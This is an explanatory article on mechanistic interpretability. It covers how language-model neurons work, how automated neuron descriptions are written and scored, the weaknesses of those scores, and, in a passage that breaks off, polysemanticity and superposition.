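# Knowing which neurons respond without knowing how a large neural network produces its outputs

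## What a unit in a language model is and what explaining an output requires

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The computation depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that engineers don't choose themselves. These numbers start out random, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts them after each of trillions of attempts to predict the next word, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes. The finished model can answer questions and write programs, but nobody wrote down the procedure it uses to do so.

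Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the procedures a trained network uses to produce its outputs. Its researchers can record and change any number a model computes. They have found components that respond to plural nouns, to places in Texas and to the capitals of American states. Explaining how such a response contributes to an answer is much harder, and many claims to have understood a model rest on evidence that does not show this.

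### From a prompt to the next word

An English speaker continues the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1b, a small open model, gets such sentences right.

Pythia-1b is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This prompt has five, one per word. A longer word may be split into several tokens. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a vector for each token, which in Pythia-1b is a list of 2,048 numbers.

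That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after layer i as the sum of the stream after layer i−1, the attention output and the MLP output. Layers only add to the stream, so a layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding its opposite.

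Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads (eight per layer in Pythia-1b). Each head assigns weights to the current token and those before it, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Without attention, the stream at "cabinet" would contain no information about "keys". The MLP block works on each position separately.

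After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit, which is that token's score as a continuation, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pythia-1b gets the sentence right if "are" has a higher logit than "is".

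### The neuron

A unit, in what follows, is any single component that researchers can measure or switch off, such as an attention head or a neuron. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block, and its output is a single number for each token, the activation. In most current models the neurons are gated: each has a gate vector g, a second input vector u and an output vector w, all fixed once training ends. If x is the residual stream at one token, rescaled to a standard size, then

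activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the neuron adds its activation times w to the residual stream at that token. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing, which gives a large number when they point the same way. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero, so the gate lets the second factor through or mostly blocks it. With g·x = 2 and u·x = 3 the activation is about 5.3. With g·x = −2 it is about −0.7.

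*Prox* (2026) describes this design, called SwiGLU, as the most widely adopted gated variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Older models such as Pythia-1b apply a similar curve to a single dot product. Gating allows a neuron's activation to be large in either direction. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives every neuron in one Llama model two written descriptions, one for its strongly positive activations and one for its strongly negative ones.

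The SiLU curve acts on each neuron's value separately but not on the individual entries of the residual stream. This is a technical reason to treat neurons, rather than those entries, as natural units. Even so, a neuron may not have a single intelligible role, and many appear to have several.

The output vector w determines the neuron's direct contribution to the answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that, before a final rescaling, the neuron moves a token's logit by its activation times the dot product of w with that token's stored vector. Anyone with the weights can therefore list the words a neuron promotes and suppresses. The list doesn't show what the neuron does in practice, because later layers also process the neuron's output, which can affect the answer indirectly. Ahmad and colleagues tested components whose output vectors promoted or suppressed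 words for truth and falsity on true-or-false questions, and found that some had no effect on the model's verdict and others pushed against it. A high activation means a large addition to the stream, but the addition may point in a direction that makes no difference to the answer, so Keller and Eisenmann's introduction is a little too quick to equate a high activation with a high impact on the output.

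The number of neurons in a model is the number of layers times the number of neurons per layer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to six open models. The largest open models now divide each MLP block into hundreds of small ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 385 experts of 3,072 neurons. In each layer, one expert is always used and six more are chosen for each token. The counts below for the three newest models are calculated from the layer sizes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

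| Model | Layers | Neurons | Neurons used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 131,072 | all |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 458,752 | all |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 2.3 million | all |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40 | 35 million | 0.65 million |
| GLM-5 | 78 | 39.5 million | 1.4 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 72 million | 1.3 million |

Most of the detailed findings about neurons come from models in the upper half of this table.

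### Four questions about a unit

Someone who says that a neuron "handles plurals" could be answering any of four questions:

- **Response:** on which inputs does the unit's activation rise or fall?
- **Effect:** does the output change when somebody removes or alters the unit?
- **Path:** through which later units does its signal reach the output?
- **Procedure:** what computation do the units carry out together?

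Yao and colleagues have at least partly answered each question for the keys and the cabinet. They found ten neurons, spread over layers 1 to 12, that respond strongly to plural subjects. The same neurons respond to singular subjects about as they do to words that are not nouns, so they detect plurals rather than grammatical number in general.

That finding doesn't establish how the neurons affect the output. A neuron could respond to plurals but serve a purpose unrelated to verbs, or none. Even when a neuron does affect the verb, its response doesn't reveal the direction of the effect. At "cabinet", where the model has to produce the verb, Yao and colleagues found some neurons that promote the correct form and others that seem to oppose it, all active in the same sentences. To measure effects, they had to intervene on the units. Their proposed circuit, a small set of units said to carry out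 the task, consists of the ten plural detectors, one attention head and eight neurons at "cabinet". In the intact model, the correct verb form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. When they replaced the whole circuit's activations with average values, a form of ablation, the ratio fell to about 2. When they inserted the values from the partner sentence, "The key to the cabinet", the wrong form became about 10 times as probable as the right one. On their scales, which use logarithms of these ratios, the circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient.

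A neuron's response can be an even poorer guide to its effect on the output. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and sorted 23 of the neurons involved into six groups by their descriptions, among them "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Reducing the "Texas" group's activations made the model name the capitals of other states. Altering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged, although the question mentions a state and an obvious way to answer it is to identify that state first. (The test covered only the top answer, so the group may still affect the probabilities of other answers.) Another neuron has the description *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. Scaling that neuron alone changed the model's answer from the capital to the state on most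 of the 50 questions of this type.

Measuring a neuron's effect on an output reveals little about the path that effect takes. Yao and colleagues studied copies of Pythia-1b saved at many points in its training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the model was already 99.0% accurate at subject-verb agreement, compared with 94.8% at the end. Some of the same neurons mattered throughout, but their signal reached the verb mainly through head 7 of layer 15 early in training and mainly through head 7 of layer 13 by the end. Only switching those neurons off would have shown that they mattered both times, but not that the route had changed. To find the route, Yao and colleagues altered a neuron and measured the shift in verb preference, then altered it again while holding what one head received from that position at its original value. The part of the shift that disappeared must have travelled through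 that head.

Yao and colleagues propose that the neurons at "keys" register and amplify the plural signal, the head carries it to "cabinet", and the neurons there convert it into a verb form. The path supports these steps but does not establish which rule the model uses to select the noun. "Use the number of the grammatical subject" and "use the number of the first noun" both lead from "keys" to "are" by the same route, and separating them would take a sentence like "Behind the cabinets the key". Neither rule seems quite right, because the mistakes the model still makes at the end of training come in sentences where the nearer noun differs in number from the subject. The origin of the plural signal is also unsettled. Yao and colleagues suspect the first layer's MLP, but ablating it damages the model so broadly that they left it out. They do not regard their circuit as the complete mechanism,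 and they note that a second head and some neurons at "to" also carry part of the signal.

### What a mechanistic account must do

Philosophers of science have spent decades studying what makes an explanation mechanistic, mostly with biology in mind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies that work to neural networks. On the definition it adopts, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. Describing a regularity, however accurately, does not explain it in this sense. Mechanistic explanations are useful in practice because someone who knows the parts and what they do also knows where to intervene.

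Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions that an explanation must meet. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Correlations don't meet this condition, and neither do appeals to purpose. "This neuron is there to detect plurals", like "the heart is there to pump blood", may be true but doesn't explain how. The explanation must also be ontic, meaning that it refers to things really present in the network rather than to convenient fictions. It must be about the model itself, the network that outputs probabilities, and not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling software around it. Finally, it must be falsifiable.

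The explanation of the agreement circuit is falsifiable. The head in layer 13 outputs a vector of 256 numbers, and Yao and colleagues claimed that the plural signal occupies a single direction within it. They searched for the direction using one set of sentences and tested it on others. Swapping only that direction between partner sentences moved the verb preference 71% of the way to its opposite, while swapping the other 255 dimensions moved it slightly away from it. These tests could easily have contradicted the claim, whereas a claim that some neuron "is involved in grammar" would be much harder to disprove.

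Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer. The second standard is much stricter, because many different algorithms can produce the same outputs. In the rest of this text, a mechanistic account means a description of the steps by which inputs become outputs, precise enough to predict what the model will do on new inputs and under interventions. By that definition, the agreement circuit is a good part of an account, but it lacks the early steps and leaves out some of the computation that takes other paths.

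Researchers disagree about how detailed the steps should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can approximate to varying degrees. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists study cells and organs without asking which are the real components of an animal. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for, which brings the two positions closer. A regulator who wants a guarantee needs more precision than an engineer who wants to steer a model away from one bad habit. Either way, the explanation can be tested. An explanation in terms of attention heads, for example, should predict what happens when somebody intervenes on those heads, even if it doesn't describe single neurons.

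The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that fully understanding an information-processing system means understanding it at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, the problem is to predict a verb that agrees with its subject, the procedure is something like "register the number, carry it forward, choose the form", and the implementation is matrix multiplication on computer chips. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, like Keller and Eisenmann, judge the implementation of language models to be well understood. Most of what is not yet understood is at the algorithmic level, which includes the question about procedure.

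### Why full access is not yet an explanation

Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers have every weight, can measure every activation exactly, and can repeat any experiment with identical results. One could argue that the complete record of a model's arithmetic on a prompt is already a mechanistic account, because it is causal, has no gaps, refers only to real parts of the model, and would be refuted by a single wrong number.

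The record of a forward pass meets all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, at least on a literal reading, but it fails another requirement they set in the same work, that an explanation must compress. Someone who understands a pendulum can replace a long table of its positions with one equation and a starting point, then work out positions that the table doesn't list. The record of a forward pass doesn't make this possible. For the five tokens of "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1b computes about 655,000 neuron activations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would compute about 6.6 million for a prompt of the same length. Those activations apply only to that prompt, so finding out what the model does with "The key to the cabinets" requires running it again, which anyone could do without understanding it. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but explains nothing.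 The shorter description must also be one that a person can reason with.

Nothing guarantees that such a description exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that it does. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, though they accept that a model may in some cases have memorised its answers or may rely on a collection of faulty heuristics. The evidence so far is mixed. Eighteen neurons and one attention head explain much of verb agreement in a small model. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues began with 257 neurons that scored high on attribution, a fast estimate of how much each contributed to the output, and chose by hand the 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. Those 23 give a readable account involving Dallas, Texas and Austin, but the account omits the other 234 high-scoring neurons.

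## Finding the units that respond to an input and describing them

Arora and colleagues could sort neurons into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital" because each neuron already had a written description of what it responds to. Researchers used to write such descriptions by hand after reading examples. But Llama 3.1 8B alone has nearly half a million neurons, so language models now do most of the writing and checking.

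### From a corpus to a description

Researchers first run the model on a corpus, a large collection of texts, and record every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they keep the excerpts in which its activation peaks highest, called its top-activating examples. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, cut into excerpts of at most 95 tokens. They split the corpus into three equal parts so they could write descriptions from one and test them on another.

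They also collected each neuron's most negative examples for the second of its two descriptions. Sometimes the two sets of examples are related. For one neuron, the most positive examples mention the eastern Sierra and East Coast breweries, and the most negative mention Portland, Puget Sound and a town in Washington State.

Top examples show what a neuron responds to most strongly. They don't show how much it responds to everything else, which takes a comparison between two sets of inputs. One simple measure is a selectivity index. If A is the neuron's mean activation on the inputs of interest and B is its mean activation on the comparison inputs, then

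selectivity = (A − B) / (A + B).

If the mean responses are 0.9 and 0.1, the index is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. An index of 0 means the neuron responds equally to both sets, and an index of 1 means its mean response to the comparison set is zero.

The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, so means of 0.009 and 0.001 give the same 0.8 as means of 0.9 and 0.1. It also doesn't show how responses vary across inputs. A comparison mean of 0.1 could come from a faint response to every comparison input, or from a response of 1.0 to one input in ten and none to the rest. And the formula is meant for activations that are never negative. Means of 0.9 and −0.1 give an index of 1.25, which has no clear meaning, so anyone using it on a gated neuron has to treat positive and negative activations separately.

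The meaning of a high index depends on the comparison inputs. If somebody had tested the plural detectors in Pythia-1b on plural nouns, with only verbs and adverbs for comparison, their index would have been high, but so would the index of neurons that respond to all nouns. Yao and colleagues could rule out that reading because they also tested singular subjects. Researchers use the same kind of contrast, borrowed from brain imaging, to pick out whole groups of units. Even with well-chosen comparison inputs, a high index describes a neuron's response and doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

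Researchers also choose how much of a neuron's activation range to describe. Choi and colleagues described only the extremes, because earlier researchers had found top examples informative. But they noticed that some behaviours they wanted to understand depended on weaker activity. Neurons with high attribution on a prompt sometimes activated much less on it than on their top examples. The description of such a neuron may be accurate but not apply to that prompt.

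A language model called the explainer then writes the description. In Transluce's version, it reads 10 to 20 top examples in which markers surround the most strongly activating tokens. It produces 25 candidate descriptions, and the researchers keep the one that best predicts the neuron's activations on new text. The candidates can differ widely. The examples for one neuron in Llama's last layer included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Among five sampled descriptions, one that listed the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. Another, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which someone reading the examples quickly might well have preferred, scored 0.01.

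### Scoring a description by simulating the neuron

Those scores come from a second model, the simulator. It receives the description and some new excerpts, but not the activations, and it predicts how active the neuron will be at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the actual activations a:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²),

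where i runs over the tokens and a bar marks an average. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

If the activations on a five-token passage are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1 and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.99, although the predicted peak is little more than half the real one. If the simulator predicts the same peak one token too early, the correlation is −0.28. So the score depends mostly on whether the predicted activity is in the right places, and errors of overall size have little effect on it.

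Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, with GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. GPT-4 wrote each description from five top excerpts of 64 tokens, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The average score was 0.151, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. It reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, but said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Human-written explanations were still better than GPT-4's.

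A year and a half later, Choi and colleagues reversed that last result. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, their automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, even though the expert could revise each description after seeing its score. The automated descriptions cost about 4.6 cents per neuron. The expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, describing all of Llama's neurons would take roughly 27,500 hours, even if each description covered only one sign of the neuron's activation.

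The 0.61 depends partly on the simulator. Choi and colleagues had trained theirs on automated descriptions, which might favour descriptions of the same kind, so they repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but scores had dropped by more than a third for the same descriptions of the same neurons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in such scores, so scores from different projects are hard to compare.

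A scorer may not need the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines this problem with test items reconstructed from Delphi, an open-source scoring program. In one of Delphi's tasks, a judge sees excerpts with marked words and decides whether the marks fit a description. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.935 in one configuration. A simulation that always put the peak at the same position scored 0.466. Anyone who reports a score should therefore also report what a scorer gets with no description, or with a description of another neuron.

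The method also tends to miss when a description is too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that develops Delphi, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case where the feature fires, but also many where it doesn't. A test built from top examples and a few random excerpts will contain many instances of "don't stop" and hardly any other uses of "stop", so the description scores well.

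*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) calculates how easily scoring can miss an error in a description. OpenAI's scores used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but have the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but the scoring can reveal the error only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If a fraction q of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q when q is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time.

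### How the corpus can decide the description

A unit's top examples come from a particular corpus, and a different corpus can make the same unit seem to respond to something else. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied BERT, a language model that researchers often use to turn sentences into vectors. They ran BERT on sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

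The Quora questions that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as talks about a football stadium and an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each set suggests a clear description of the unit, but the three descriptions have nothing in common.

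Other units behaved like unit 221. Annotators looked at the top ten sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen units, and for 80% of the units both annotators found a pattern. They found one in only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences, so the patterns were real properties of the examples. But each unit showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Random directions in BERT's vector space, which don't correspond to any unit, seemed meaningful about as often (82%).

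Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to the shape of the space. Sentences from one source cluster together, and within the cluster, sentences on similar topics lie close to each other. The few sentences at the far edge of the cluster in any direction will therefore resemble one another because they are neighbours, not because they share something that increases along that direction. The annotators' eagerness to find patterns also contributed. One found patterns in 56% of the sets, and another found 1.6 patterns per set.

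They also found some meanings that held across sources. For each unit, they sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four sources, which is far more than chance would produce but means that few of the trends seen in one source held in all of them.

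This may not fully apply to current work because the units were the 768 entries of BERT's final vector, not the hidden units of an MLP block, so there was less technical reason to expect each to have its own meaning. The lesson about testing still holds for MLP neurons. Testing a description on new excerpts, as Choi and colleagues did, guards against patterns that exist only in the examples used to write it. But it can't expose a pattern that exists only in web text and chats if the new excerpts are the same kinds of text.

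### Stricter tests of OpenAI's descriptions

Huang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's descriptions directly. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8, and read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on every word or phrase that fits it and on nothing else. They used two sets of test sentences. For the first, a language model listed words that fit the description and put them into sentences. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fit the description.

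On average, 64% of the words that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this top group, higher simulation scores were not associated with better results (the correlation was −0.1).

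This standard is demanding because it counted any activation above zero as a response, whereas GPT-4 had written the descriptions from only the strongest examples. The descriptions may still be accurate for strong activations. But the missing responses to Thursday are a different kind of error, because the description predicted activity where there was none.

Part of the problem is vague wording. One description is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It is hard to say what would refute a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better than English for describing neurons.

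Huang and colleagues then tested whether neurons with a given description carry the concept it names. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model should output 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the output to 2001. They used this kind of activation patching on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and country capitals. They selected neurons by the scores of the relevant descriptions, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations on the test inputs tracked the concept.

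Selecting neurons by description did about as well as selecting them at random on most tasks, with numbers as the one exception, so the descriptions were mostly no help in deciding which neurons to edit. Selecting by activation did far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked a concept most closely accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The recorded activations held useful information about where the model keeps a concept, but most of it was lost when GPT-4 turned them into sentences.

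Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed GPT-2 XL's answer as predicted. This may be as much because the model's computation is spread across many neurons as because the descriptions were poor. The agreement circuit and the Dallas example suggest that small sets of neurons can have a considerable effect on the output of other models.

### Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

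Explainers have improved much since GPT-4, and the most optimistic recent results come from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. They used AI agents that run experiments on a neuron and write a description from the results, instead of asking a model to describe a fixed set of examples. They argue that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable, and they give headline figures for sparsity and predictability.

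**Sparsity.** Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token. If the loss started at 2.0, a 2.9% rise would typically make the correct token about 6% less probable.

The 92.2% is a share of activations, not neurons. The researchers ranked activations separately at each token, so a neuron among the weakest at one token could be among the strongest at the next. The result doesn't mean that someone could delete nine tenths of the neurons.

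The percentage also leaves out part of the model, as inneratom-ai (2026) explains in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire. For each token, a layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects experts that together contain 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations, or 7.8%, and set the others to zero. But they left intact each layer's shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12%, still a small share, were enough to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

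The reply also gives results for 23 open models. inneratom-ai ran the same test on each to find the share of neurons it needs per token to stay within a 2.9% rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number rose in all four families without experts, though by a factor of only 1.4 in IBM's Granite. Someone reading a model neuron by neuron can therefore have more neurons to follow in a sparse model than in a smaller, less sparse one.

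Given only a description of a neuron, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy "vs random text". Random text is an easy comparison. For example, one of Goodfire's neurons responds to Colorado. Most random passages mention no American state, so a judge given the description "American states" would do almost as well on them as one given "Colorado". To tell those descriptions apart, the test would need passages about other states, such as Utah and Wyoming. The same neuron also has a rare second response, to tornadoes, but leaving it out of the description would barely lower the judge's accuracy on random text.

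Accuracy of 95% can also give the wrong idea of how often a predicted firing is real, since most neurons are silent on most text. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge is right on 95% of the passages in which the neuron fires and on 95% of those in which it doesn't, and that it fires in one passage out of 100. Then 10,000 passages would divide as follows:

| | Judge predicts firing | Judge predicts silence | Total |
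|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Neuron is silent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 predicted firings, or about 16%, would be real. For half of them to be real, the judge's false-alarm rate on the silent passages could be no higher than about 1%. An engineer choosing which of two descriptions suits a neuron can tolerate the false alarms, but they are too frequent for someone who wants to infer from the text alone that a neuron for, say, deception is active.

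**Simulating activations.** Tigges and colleagues also had a model simulate neurons token by token, as OpenAI had done, but they scored the simulations by their effect on the predictions of the model being studied. Ablating a neuron damages those predictions, and putting the simulated activations in its place undid 73% of the damage.

The 73% is a share of the restorable damage, which may be less than the total. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and 0.008 of that is restorable, a 73% recovery removes about 0.0058, or 58% of the whole increase. The figure is for stretches of text where the neuron is highly active. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't show how much removing the neuron harms the model.

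This test is still better than correlation, because a prediction error lowers a description's score only if the error affects the model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* traces the idea to Bills and colleagues, who checked their own scores against an ablation-based measure that took more compute.

In a further test, a model used the descriptions to write new passages, and these made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to achieve that. But the test doesn't show that a description is complete. Text full of references to Colorado could make the Colorado neuron fire more strongly than anything in the corpus, whether or not the description mentioned tornadoes.

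These results are much stronger than OpenAI's in 2023, but they concern a narrower claim than the one Huang and colleagues tested. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and their simulations apply to those. A description can do well on them and still misdescribe the other 94% of the neuron's activations. Goodfire argues that these other activations have little effect, and the sparsity result supports this for average loss. However, weak activations can matter a lot on a few tokens without changing the average much, and Choi and colleagues had found cases where they seemed to matter.

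It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond this model. Herbst, Wermter and Lee's *The Expert Strikes Back* compared mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones and found that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic, so Goodfire may have picked a favourable case. inneratom-ai suggests that these neurons look selective because a router decides which tokens each expert receives, so they only ever see a pre-sorted selection. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. Nobody has yet repeated that check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Goodfire's broader claim that most neurons have one dominant function is part of a dispute over polysemanticity, in which Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*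 takes the most confident position.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results rest on and proposes some less ordinary ones: gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself. People want to understand models partly to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on familiar text has not yet been tested in those situations. Bolukbasi and colleagues' descriptions failed even when the text changed only from Quora to Wikipedia.

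### What a description of firing leaves out

A description could pass every one of these tests, letting a reader predict the neuron's activation on any text, and still leave out what the neuron does to the output. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Later layers might use its activation to capitalize the next word, or to help count sentences. The description "full stops" is equally correct in both cases.

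Some researchers now write two descriptions of the same neurons. *ADAG* (2026) gives groups of neurons one description for the input tokens that activate them and another for the output tokens they promote or suppress. The output descriptions have their own simulation test, in which the simulator reads a prompt with several possible continuations and predicts, from −10 to 10, how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses each one.

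A description of the inputs that activate a neuron can leave out its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct helps the model produce the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. These prompts have little in common, so a list of the neuron's top examples might seem to have no theme, even though the neuron has the same effect in both cases. The direction of that effect is also easy to get wrong. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector and makes the words that vector promotes less likely. Transluce's database describes when this neuron is active but doesn't mention John, so a search for that name would not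 have found it.

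## Deciding whether a neuron has one job

Llama's "John" neuron appears to have at least two unrelated jobs when judged by the text that activates it, but only one when judged by what it adds to the output. The difference matters because researchers long saw neurons with several unrelated jobs, called polysemantic neurons, as the main obstacle to studying networks one neuron at a time. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that such neurons are much rarer than the field had believed.

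### Why polysemantic neurons were an obstacle

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher can't tell from its activation alone which of the two is in the picture. Similarly, a strong connection from this neuron to a later one might carry information about cats, cars or both, and switching the neuron off might impair the recognition of both.

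Language models looked worse in two results from 2023 that Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic researchers graded the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

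The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. On this view, the mix of concepts a neuron responds to is arbitrary. Cats and cars share a neuron only because they don't interfere with each other, and another pairing would have worked almost as well. Knowing that a neuron responds to cats would then not help an investigator predict what else it responds to.

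### Three concepts in two dimensions

A network with two neurons can represent three concepts if it gives each one a direction instead of a neuron. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first number in each pair is neuron 1's activation and the second is neuron 2's. When several concepts are present, their vectors add. A later layer reads a concept back out by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's direction.

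| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat readout | Car readout | Tree readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

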